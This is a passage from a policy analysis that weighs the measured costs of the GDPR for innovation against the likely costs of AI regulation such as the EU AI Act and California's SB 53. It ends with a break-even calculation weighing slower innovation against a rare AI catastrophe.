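| European Union | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| United States | 200 | 260 | 30% |

European deals would have reached 130 a month if they had grown as fast as American ones, but there were 110. The researchers would report that the law reduced European deals by about 15%, even though the number of deals went up.

The estimate is right only if European and American deals would have grown at the same rate without the law. Researchers can check whether the two moved together before 2018, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without the law. Suppose an American boom unrelated to privacy accounted for 30 of the 60 extra American deals. Without that boom, American deals would have grown by 15%, the expected European figure would have been 115, and the apparent effect of the law would have shrunk to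 about 4%.

The method also needs a comparison group that the law did not affect, which is hard to find because the law covers any foreign company with European customers.

### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, the main source of apps for Android phones, from mid-2016 to late 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but about 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of available apps fell by about a third over 2018, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47% after the law took effect.

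The apps that left had only about 3% of the market between them. The loss of new apps could matter much more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. If a law halves the number of attempts, it may prevent nearly half of the successes too. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, or 17.5% if developers can partly predict success.

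This study did not use difference-in-differences because the researchers could not find an unaffected group of apps. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers left the store. For developers in six other countries, including India and Japan, the figure was between 38% and 50%. Janßen and colleagues took this to mean that the law had affected apps worldwide, but a change Google made everywhere would produce the same pattern.

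Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google was a more likely cause of the fall in apps on its store than the law was. In December 2017 the company announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and in 2018 it removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. It was also removing apps that collected sensitive information without a privacy policy. The store lost almost 117,000 apps in a single day about eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the total in its store declined only gradually.

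Kollnig and Binns add that Europe produced less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue. A developer put off by the law could have withdrawn only from Europe and kept most of its income. But Janßen and colleagues found that the missing apps had also disappeared from stores outside the EU, which is easier to explain if Google removed them.

Apps that asked for access to sensitive information were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that did not. The privacy law might have caused this, but so might Google's removal of apps without privacy policies.

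The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But the decline began in both stores before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app business may have been slowing down anyway, and it is hard to tell which without a comparison group.

More direct evidence comes from a survey of 650 German app developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Kollnig and Binns also accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable. Consumers probably lost some apps because of the law, but the claim that it eliminated a third of apps is poorly supported.

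### Fewer venture capital deals

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared the EU with the United States and the rest of the world on venture capital deals, in which investors fund young companies in return for part-ownership. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that the EU had 26.1% fewer deals a month than it would have had by keeping pace with the United States. The shortfall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

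In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the three economists and a colleague later found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in the United States. Deals led by European investors fell by 13%, but that drop was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors. An investor in California may find it hard to judge whether a German start-up is complying with a new law, so it makes sense to rely on a partner who knows the country.

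The timing supports the claim that the GDPR was responsible, since most of the change came after the law took effect in 2018, not when the EU adopted it in 2016. A general European slump would not easily explain why companies that used a lot of data did worse than others. An American boom cannot be the whole explanation either, because the comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

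The size of the effect is less certain. If the law leads an investor to fund a company in Boston instead of one in Paris, the European count falls and the American count rises, so the gap between them overstates what Europe lost. Jia and colleagues found signs of such a shift towards investing at home.

Some of the drop may also have been temporary. It was larger in the first six months than in the next six, and the data in these studies stop in 2019. Martin and von Grafenstein summarise the results as a fall of roughly 22% to 25% in the number of deals. Although they note that total venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, they still consider the results worrying. But venture capital is an input to innovation, and none of these studies counts the products that the missing companies would have made.

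### Less data and less computing

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used unusually detailed records from a large cloud provider, which rents data storage and computing power to other firms. For storage, they compared about 16,000 EU firms with a similar number of American ones. They left out firms that used data centres on both continents, because the law would have covered only part of those firms' data.

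In the second year after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. European demand for cloud services still grew, roughly quadrupling between 2018 and 2022, but American use apparently grew even faster.

Demirer and colleagues then estimated the law's cost by treating it as something like a tax on data. They calculated that EU firms behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive. But data storage is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only about 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software. Across the industries studied, that came to about €18 billion a year.

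Martin and von Grafenstein reject this cost estimate. The calculation assumes that the GDPR made storing data more expensive relative to computing, but the law regulates data "processing", which includes both. Firms also tend to complain that they don't know what the law allows, or believe that it forbids a project altogether, and these problems are not much like a small increase in the cost of each gigabyte.

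Martin and von Grafenstein also doubt that the law caused the gap in cloud use. Manufacturers had the largest drop, storing 40% less data than expected, while software and service firms, which generally use more personal data, cut back less. They suspect that the gap had more to do with AI, which uses a lot of data and computing. Investment in AI more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 but stagnated in Europe.

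In a revised version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues reply that manufacturers also hold personal data about employees and customers, and that firms with less sophisticated systems may have complied by storing less data. They got similar results when they looked only at start-ups or only at firms with a single cloud provider, so switching to rival services probably does not explain the gap.

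The AI explanation also has weaknesses. It does not obviously explain why manufacturers had the largest drop, and an AI boom would probably widen the gap in computing at least as much as the gap in storage. European cloud use does seem to have grown more slowly, but how much of that difference the GDPR caused is still unsettled.

### More small improvements, fewer new inventions

Apps, investment and cloud use measure innovation only indirectly for most firms. Knut Blind, Crispin Niebel and Christian Rammer studied innovation itself, using surveys of German firms by ZEW, an economic research institute. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the three researchers found that up to 2020 the GDPR had not reduced total innovation, measured by sales of new products and by cost savings.

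The law did change the kind of innovation firms produced. Sales from incremental innovations, which are new to the firm but not to the market, rose by 1.8%, while sales from radical innovations, which are new to the market, fell by 0.9%. For example, an insurer makes an incremental innovation when it copies a rival's online claims form, whereas the first insurer to set prices from driving data made a radical one. The change occurred mainly among smaller and younger firms, firms that sold to other businesses, and firms in services and fields that depend on expert knowledge.

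The three researchers suggest that the law forced firms to reorganise their data, which showed them ways to improve existing products. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms had to change products to comply with the law, and that many of these changes may have counted as innovations even though customers would not pay extra for them. Firms that said the GDPR was hampering innovation also sold more incremental innovations, so they apparently did not think these innovations made up for what they had lost.

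A patent study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente fits this explanation fairly well. They found that the GDPR increased research and patenting of technology that helps firms comply, while the total number of new patents did not change. Presumably, some inventors switched to compliance technology from other work.

These effects are small, so how much they matter depends largely on whether they last. A single 0.9% drop in sales from radical innovations would do little harm, but the same drop every year for ten years would leave those sales almost 9% lower. The data do not show which happened.

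### What German companies reported

Survey results are much more negative. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asks companies whether the GDPR caused any innovation project to fail, or stopped them from attempting one, in the previous 12 months. In 2019, 14% said yes, compared with between 56% and 100% in every survey from 2020 to 2024.

Martin and von Grafenstein think the law's effects may have taken time to appear. That is plausible, but such a large jump in one year also makes the measure look unstable. A figure of 100% is hard to take literally, because projects often fail for several reasons and a manager may find it easier to blame a regulation than a poor idea. The surveys also do not show whether a company lost one small experiment or its most promising product.

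ZEW's figures are less extreme. In 2019, 35% of firms said that the GDPR had complicated innovation, fewer than 5% said it had made innovation easier, and 40% said it had made no difference. Complaints were most common in finance, the media and professional services. In information technology and communications, about 15% of firms reported a positive effect, perhaps because some could sell compliance software.

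Both organisations found that a growing share of companies thought the GDPR hindered their use of AI. In Bitkom's 2024 survey, 52% of companies said it obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier. ZEW found that 24% of firms in the information economy thought it hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020. More firms were trying to use AI by then, so these figures could have risen even if the law had become no more restrictive. In Bitkom's survey, 44% of companies also saw a benefit, saying the GDPR provided legal certainty about AI.

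### AI patents and eleven financial firms

Frey and Presidente also studied AI patents up to 2021. They separated methods that need large amounts of data, such as deep learning, from methods that need less, such as programs that follow written rules or learn from artificial data. If the GDPR makes data harder to get, inventors should move towards methods that need less of it.

Under the EU's data protection law, EU companies shifted their AI patenting slightly toward methods that need less data. Their patents for these methods rose by 1.6%, while those for data-hungry methods fell by 1.5%. Their total AI patenting fell by 1.1% after 2018. American companies remained far ahead even in methods that need less data, so the law did not give Europe a lead in a kind of AI suited to its rules.

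The best evidence of a benefit comes from large American financial companies. Ruiqi Cao and Tobias Kretschmer found that five years after the GDPR took effect, companies with a larger share of their business in Europe had invested more in AI and produced more AI innovations that raised revenue. The law required them to know what data they held, where it was and who could use it. A bank needs much the same information to train an AI model, but might otherwise put off organising its records because the work is expensive and disruptive.

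The sample contained only 11 firms, all rich and already experienced in dealing with regulators. Martin and von Grafenstein also suspect that these firms benefited from both European and American rules, because the GDPR pushed them to organise their data while looser American rules let them use it more freely. A small German manufacturer would have to do the same work without that freedom, and might never use enough AI to recover the cost.

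### Medical research

The GDPR gives health data special protection, so medical researchers might expect it to affect them strongly. Most of the evidence is individual complaints, but some are serious. A group of Scandinavian researchers who worked together for three years reported that they "spent more time ensuring GDPR compliance than on actual research activities". Doctors at a large German university hospital wanted to share data with other researchers but managed to share very little.

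Attempts to measure the law's effect are weaker. One study concluded that the GDPR had driven clinical trials out of Europe, but Martin and von Grafenstein point out that its data ran to July 2021 and did not account for Covid-19, which could have reduced the number of trials. The study also treated countries with their own privacy laws as if they had adopted the GDPR.

A Finnish study found that the GDPR did not reduce research using medical registries, which record patients' illnesses and treatments, but that a 2020 Finnish law on reusing health data did. Some complaints about the GDPR may therefore really be about national laws or how a particular hospital interprets the rules. Researchers at the German hospital noted that the Netherlands and Austria seemed to apply the GDPR in ways that made sharing easier.

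### Young firms and established ones

Studies that otherwise have little in common suggest that new and small companies suffered more than large, established ones. Venture deals fell 30% for companies no more than three years old, the shift away from radical innovation was mainly among smaller and younger firms, and the cost of data rose less for larger firms in the cloud study.

Part of the reason is that compliance is expensive. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the cost from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest firms. These figures are rough, but some of the work, such as appointing a data protection officer, costs small firms more relative to their size. Small businesses also cannot assume that regulators will ignore them, since a quarter of publicly reported fines were below €2,000.

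The other part is access to data. When a large telecom company asked its customers for new permissions, the share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%. But fewer than 5% would let it track their location, and 3.5% would let it share their data with other companies. A well-known company can still collect a good deal of data, but a start-up with few customers may depend on data that other companies can no longer freely share.

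The EU had tried to protect smaller firms. The GDPR provides for industry codes of conduct and official certificates, which can reassure companies that they are complying, and requires regulators to consider small businesses' needs when setting these up. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, data protection authorities made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone has used them.

The law created one new line of business for start-ups. Since the mid-2010s, many companies have sold software that helps businesses track the personal data they hold and handle customers' requests about it. Several have been valued at more than $1 billion, and most of the leading ones are American. The law also created demand in North America, where start-ups found more investors and a larger single market.

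### Small effects that may add up

Most of the measured effects are small. The main exceptions are the disputed app and cloud figures and the fall in venture deals. The measurements also mostly end around 2021. Martin and von Grafenstein still describe the overall effect as significant because different kinds of evidence point the same way and the surveys suggest that the burden has grown. In 2024, six years after the law took effect, nearly 80% of German companies said they had still not fully implemented it.

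This judgment about the direction of the effect is reasonable, but for recent years it depends heavily on German surveys. Germany may also be a poor guide to the rest of the EU. Von Grafenstein himself describes the German approach to compliance as extraordinarily averse to risk.

Researchers also have trouble separating the GDPR's effects from those of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 EU law that governs cookies and other access to people's devices. The directive alone had apparently changed little, but the threat of GDPR fines may have led companies to take it more seriously. If so, the two laws together caused some of the effects that studies attribute to the GDPR.

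The two reviewers disagree about why the GDPR causes harm. Martin thinks that it restricts data use too much and that lawmakers should relax its basic requirements. Von Grafenstein thinks the text is more permissive than people realise and mostly blames uncertainty. For example, the law already makes it easier to reuse data for research, but cautious institutions often do not rely on this.

One case they describe supports both views. Economists at a major European public institution wanted to collect prices from websites, but had to accept limits that made their data worse because they might have accidentally collected personal information from public product reviews. A narrower definition of personal data would have avoided the problem, but so might a clear statement that such accidents were acceptable. The EU is now considering both kinds of change. The difference matters for AI rules too,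 because clearer guidance could reduce a law's burden without weakening its protections.

### What people gained in privacy

The GDPR's main purpose was to protect people, and most of these studies do not count that benefit. The best-measured part of it is protection from online tracking, in which companies record what people do across websites or apps, and the results are fairly disappointing. On European news and media sites, the average number of cookies from outside companies fell from about 87 just before the law took effect to 32 just after, but then rose to 58.

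Phone apps changed even less. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found limited change in tracking by outside companies. A few large firms continued to control most of that tracking. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, though it had already been falling.

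The GDPR gave people more control over their data. Estimates of the share of people who refuse online tracking range from about 5% to 15%, and they can now opt out without special software. But the only study to test whether the law increased trust in companies that collect data found that it did not, and few people have used their right to move data from one service to another.

Besides regulating tracking, the law requires companies to secure their data, tell people about breaches and delete records on request. A woman who gets a dating site to erase her old messages may value that highly, as may someone whose bank details stayed safe because a shop improved its security. None of these studies estimates the value of such benefits, and Demirer and colleagues say that their cost estimates leave out the benefits of privacy.

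Janßen and colleagues roughly compared the law's costs and benefits for app users. They estimated that each user would eventually lose $28.74 a year from having fewer apps to choose from. Earlier studies suggested that people would pay between $0.25 and $2.50 a year to avoid each sensitive permission, which made the improvement in privacy worth between $1.13 and $11.25. On these figures, the law cost app users at least two and a half times what it gave them.

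The comparison is weaker than it looks. The estimated loss depends on the assumption that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps, and the researchers put little trust in its dollar value. The estimated gain counts only the permissions an app requests, not what its developer later does with the information. Users cannot easily see how their information is used, so the apps they choose are a poor guide to how much they value privacy. In the researchers' model, people seemed to prefer apps that asked for more sensitive permissions, probably because many useful apps need them, as a map app needs its user's location.

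Weak enforcement may partly explain why the law has changed tracking so little. Many websites design their consent notices so that agreeing is much easier than refusing, which Martin and von Grafenstein think violates the spirit of the GDPR and arguably its text. Regulators have mostly tolerated this. If they stopped, Europeans would probably get more privacy, but companies that depend on advertising or on other firms' data would probably lose more than existing studies have measured.

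## Whether AI rules would carry similar costs

The GDPR probably slowed some innovation in Europe, but an AI law would do the same only if it burdened firms in a similar way. A rule for the few companies that build frontier models has little in common with a rule for every firm that uses AI to screen job applicants. The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule, so it is a useful test.

### What made the GDPR expensive

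The GDPR applied to bakeries as well as Google and gave them broad principles instead of detailed instructions. It threatened large fines and imposed fixed costs that burdened small firms most. Silicon Continent, a blog by a former member of the European Parliament, compares these costs to telling everyone to buy a $1 million machine to make cookies, which Google could afford but a local bakery could not.

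The blog also describes a small Spanish company whose database of business contacts shrank from 300,000 to 15,000 on the day the GDPR took effect, because the company needed explicit consent. That is only one firm, but larger studies the blog cites suggest that big companies coped better. When websites used fewer outside technology suppliers, they tended to keep the largest ones, and market concentration rose by 17%.

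AI rules share some of these features:

| | GDPR | Rules for frontier developers | Broad rules on AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Almost every organisation | A few companies | Possibly tens of thousands of firms |
| Instructions | Mostly principles | Often vague | Depend on technical standards, which may be late |
| Maximum fines | €20 million or 4% of revenue | $1 million per violation in California; €15 million or 3% of revenue in the EU | €35 million or 7% of revenue in the EU, for banned uses |
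| Fixed costs | Heavy for small firms | Light relative to the developer's budget | Heavy for small firms |

The clearest difference is the number of companies covered. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10²⁵ training operations. Small businesses will not cross California's higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, by accident, because the paper puts the cost of training such a model at about $100 million.

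Rules for frontier AI are not much clearer than the GDPR, since terms such as "systemic risk" also need interpreting. But a regulator that oversees ten companies can answer their questions individually, which no data protection authority could do for millions of firms.

The size of fines depends more on the jurisdiction than on whether a rule covers AI or privacy. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the GDPR's maximum would be at least $20 million, or 4%. A Californian developer therefore has less reason to abandon a project for fear of one mistake. The EU's AI fines are closer to the GDPR's and could produce similar caution.

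### One fixed cost and three budgets

The AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that decides which students a university admits, to have a quality management system. This means documented procedures for testing a product and correcting its faults. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that studied the Act's costs for the European Commission, estimated in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that a firm starting from nothing would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up these procedures, plus €71,400 a year to maintain them.

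Suppose three companies each pay the higher set-up cost:

| Company's annual budget | Set-up cost of €330,000 | Yearly upkeep of €71,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up, €2 million | 16.5% | 3.6% |
| Mid-sized firm, €20 million | 1.65% | 0.36% |
| Frontier developer, €500 million | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The start-up might have to give up two or three engineers, while the frontier developer would hardly notice the expense. To feel the same strain as the start-up, the developer in the table would have to spend €82.5 million on its quality system. A frontier developer's real budget is probably larger than the one in the table. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that a single frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, with projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

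Delay is a much greater cost for the frontier developer. If a new model would bring in €100 million a month, waiting an extra month for approval would cost about 300 times as much as the quality system. Estimates of paperwork costs therefore cover much of what broad rules cost small firms, but leave out most of what strict frontier rules could cost large ones.

### The disputed price of the EU AI Act

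In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the proposed AI Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. The estimate was based on a study by CEPS and two consultancies, which found that compliance could raise the cost of an AI system by up to 17%. Opponents of the law still quote the €31 billion figure.

CEPS replied that the center had misused its 17% figure. The figure applied only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed would make up a tenth of all AI systems, and only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work, such as checking software for accuracy. If €100 million of AI spending were spread evenly across systems, a 17% cost on all of it would come to €17 million. Under CEPS's assumptions, the cost would be at most €1.7 million.

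A Commission official also called the center's cost estimates "largely overstated", according to Tech Monitor. Ben Mueller, who wrote the center's study, defended it in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He said that his figure included the cost of quality management systems, and that the debate depended on how many AI systems would count as high-risk. Commission staff had left quality systems out on the grounds that most companies that make AI already had them, which is more plausible for medical device manufacturers than for very small start-ups.

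CEPS is more convincing about the total cost, since the center applied a cost that only some systems would face to nearly all of them. But a firm whose only product is high-risk could pay the full 17% rather than the 1.7% average. Both estimates were also based on a draft, which legislators later changed, adding duties for general-purpose models that neither estimate covered.

More recent figures are not much more reliable. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which represents AI companies and wants lighter rules. The study put the annual cost at €300,000, mostly for certification. In a survey described in *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), 47% of respondents spent less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and the GDPR, though some expected project delays or expensive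 rework. Only 15 people responded, and most of their organisations were still in the early stages of preparing.

### What frontier rules cost

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53 or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The closest official estimate is for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every three months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days.

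As Rinehart (2025) explains in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours each, or $33,000 at $100 an hour. Three business groups objected that this estimate was far too low. The head of a payments company suggested a cost of between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even the highest figure is less than 0.2% of a $500 million training programme.

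But the proposal covered only reporting. SB 53 also makes large developers follow a published safety plan, and the FRONTIER Act would add audits and outside verification. If this work took 50 specialists at $400,000 a year each, it would add $20 million, or 4%, to the cost of the same programme. That would be noticeable, but probably not enough to stop the project.

Rinehart contrasts the Commerce rule with California's new privacy rules, some of which cover automated decisions about jobs, housing and loans. Officials estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours and cost a firm less than $7,000. But up to 52,326 businesses could have to comply, and even a modest duty can be very expensive in total when it applies to so many firms. The estimated first-year cost of the whole package was about $3.4 billion.

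That number depends heavily on how AI is defined. AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, defined its subject so broadly that the state's water board warned it might cover Excel workbooks, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. AEI estimated that the bill would cost each firm between $2 million and $6 million over ten years, but this is weak evidence because the estimate came from asking chatbots. Rinehart tried the same method on the Commerce rule and got answers from 280 to 1,140 hours per company for the first year.

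Official estimates can also be badly wrong. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, which found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours. The gap between a few companies and 52,326 is much more reliable than any of the hourly figures.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission considers parts of the EU's digital rulebook too burdensome. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that it said could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (European Commission, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025). One part would amend the AI Act, and the other would amend the GDPR and related laws.

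The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to begin. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, those rules will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

The European Commission justified the delay partly by saying that the technical standards were not ready and that some countries had been slow to appoint authorities. Without standards, a company may know that its hiring software must be accurate but not which test would prove it. The Commission warned that this could significantly raise compliance costs. Firms faced much the same problem under the GDPR, which is a reason to publish instructions before they have to comply.

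The law also extends some relief for small companies, including simpler technical documentation, to slightly larger ones. Eunews reports an expected saving of at least €225 million a year. But repeated changes also burden companies. In March the German AI Association (2026) complained that companies could not plan around the Commission's original proposal, which tied the start of the rules to when standards became available. The final law uses fixed dates instead.

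The omnibus left the Act's rules for general-purpose models unchanged, according to Heuking (2026), another law firm. So European legislators trying to reduce the AI Act's burden relaxed its broad rules on uses but kept the duties on model developers. This fits the view that breadth and missing instructions caused most of the trouble, though it does not prove that the developers' rules impose little burden.

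The GDPR part is still under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed on their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data rather than narrow it, make it easier to train AI, and set clearer standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

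*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that campaigners call the AI training provision a "blanket permission". The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks there had paused after a split within the largest political group. Eight years after the GDPR took effect, reducing its burden has proved slow, and legislators should expect similar difficulty if they write an AI law badly.

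### Costs outside the companies covered

A rule for five developers can affect thousands of other firms. If testing delays a model by three months, every company that planned to build a product on it also waits. Data protection law has already caused similar delays in Europe. Google released its Bard chatbot in most of the world in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. A European start-up that wanted to build on a model delayed in this way would have fallen two months behind its American rivals without breaking any rule itself.

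Firms may also be more cautious than the law requires. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies to treat SB 53 as a near-term priority if they train or substantially modify very large models, or partner with developers of such models. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) tells companies that deploy frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. It normally won't apply to a hospital that only buys access to a chatbot, but the hospital may still pay a lawyer to confirm this. That is a minor expense compared with reorganising all its records, which the GDPR could require.

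State rules can also spread beyond the state. Brookings expects SB 53 to become a national standard in practice because most major developers operate in California and are unlikely to follow different safety practices in each state. Using one set of practices would save them from maintaining several systems, but any mistake in California's rules would also affect companies elsewhere.

The strongest indirect objection is Sacks's point that a fixed threshold covers more companies over time. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered only a handful of models when legislators first proposed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI count of 30 by early 2025, six of them released within two months. Revenue tests make such growth less likely, since cheaper computing does not by itself give a start-up $500 million in sales. But they would not stop a future legislature from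 deliberately applying frontier duties to ordinary software.

### French firms with 49 employees

Thresholds spare small companies, but they can also discourage them from growing. French labour law imposes many more duties on a firm once it has 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this jump to study how such rules affect innovation. If a firm with 49 employees invents something profitable, it may need to hire more people and take on the cost of those duties, so it has less reason to innovate.

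The three economists found a sharp fall in the share of innovative firms just below the threshold of 50 employees. Firms usually innovated more when outside events raised demand for their products, but those just below the threshold responded much less. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. Four fifths of the loss came from firms innovating less, and the rest from factors such as fewer firms starting up.

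The losses were confined to incremental innovation. According to a Cato Institute summary, a firm that innovates despite the rules will aim for a large success, since there is little point in growing from 49 employees to 51. German evidence on the GDPR shows the opposite pattern, with fewer radical innovations and more incremental ones. The type of rule may explain the difference, because a rule that makes growth more expensive discourages small gains, while limits on data can block an unfamiliar product altogether.

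France has many firms near 50 employees, but only a few AI developers are near $500 million in revenue, so a similar threshold for frontier AI should do much less damage to the overall economy. The damage could still matter if those few are the main challengers to the largest companies. If a developer had $495 million in revenue and full compliance would cost $5 million a year, a $10 million contract would push it over the threshold, and compliance would use up half the contract's value. The developer might refuse a contract that small, but not one worth $200 million.

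Companies can also change what they do to avoid falling under a rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high costs and heavy fines encourage firms to follow the letter of the AI Act while avoiding its purpose. For example, a developer might stop training just short of a computing threshold. Adding duties in stages, as the FRONTIER Act would, gives developers less reason to stay below each threshold because each one adds fewer duties.

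### Drug approval

Pre-release approval is much stricter than disclosure, and the longest record of its effects comes from medicine. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, used this requirement to hold up thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in many other countries. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, but fewer than 20 in the United States.

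Congress responded in 1962 with a stricter law, under which companies must also prove that a drug works. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Later researchers pointed out that drug innovation also fell in Britain during the 1960s, though less sharply. The law therefore probably caused only part of the American decline, and a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerated its effect, as with the GDPR.

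Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that sped up drug reviews. Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs submitted in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe at 56,000 years of life, a deliberately high estimate.

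On those figures, the slower reviews before 1992 led to more deaths than they prevented. But the study compares fast reviews with slow ones, not with having no review at all, and thalidomide shows how much harm a review can prevent. The FDA became faster largely because it had more staff, while the legal standard for approval stayed much the same. An AI regulator with too few testers could cause months of delay without improving safety, so its budget may matter as much as its powers.

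Philipson and colleagues could do this calculation because many patients took each drug and doctors recorded what happened to them. Frontier AI has no comparable record. Economists could estimate what it would cost to delay a model by a month for review, but the review's main benefit would be a lower chance of a disaster, which is harder to estimate because no such disaster has ever happened.

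## Weighing slower innovation against rare catastrophe

Two people could agree on how much an AI rule would slow innovation and what it might prevent, and still disagree about whether to pass it. One may care more about patients who need new drugs now, the other about a disaster that will probably never happen. Although nobody can measure the chance of that disaster directly, it is possible to calculate how much a rule would have to reduce it to justify slower innovation.

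### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a testing rule costs society $10 billion a year, mostly by delaying useful products, and that the catastrophe it might prevent would kill a million people. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, so the harm would come to $10 trillion. To break even, the rule would have to lower the yearly probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points ($10 billion divided by $10 trillion), for example from 0.5% to 0.4%.

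| Case | Yearly cost of the rule | Harm from the catastrophe | Reduction needed in the yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 billion | $10 trillion (1 million deaths) | 0.1 points |
| Longer delays | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1 point |
| Delays also cost 1,000 lives a year | $20 billion | $10 trillion | 0.2 points |
| Smaller catastrophe | $10 billion | $100 billion (10,000 deaths) | 10 points |
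| Larger catastrophe | $10 billion | $1,000 trillion (100 million deaths) | 0.001 points |

If the rule cost ten times as much, it would have to reduce the risk by ten times as much to be worthwhile, but a tenth of the reduction would be enough if the harm were ten times as large. Estimates of the harm vary much more than estimates of the cost, so they probably matter more in deciding whether the rule is worthwhile. An accident that killed 50 people, roughly the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe, would do $500 million of harm, and this rule would not be worth having even if it prevented one every year.

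The size of the existing risk also limits what a rule can achieve. For someone who puts the risk at 1% a year, the rule in the starting case needs to remove only a tenth of it to be worthwhile, but someone who puts the risk at 0.05% would reject the same rule even if it removed all of it.

The calculation assumes that the rule prevents the catastrophe. If the rule only postpones it, as might happen when a freely available AI model catches up a year later, the gain is much smaller. At an interest rate of 4%, postponing a loss by one year is worth about 4% of the loss, so to break even, the rule in the starting case would have to postpone a catastrophe with about a 2.5% chance of happening. The rule is worth more if people use the extra time to prepare.

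Jones applies similar arithmetic to the whole economy. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. Spread over 20 years, that sum could justify spending 5% of output a year, if the spending worked well enough. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death. The value of a life is well established in American policy, but nobody has measured how much risk each dollar of AI safety spending would remove.

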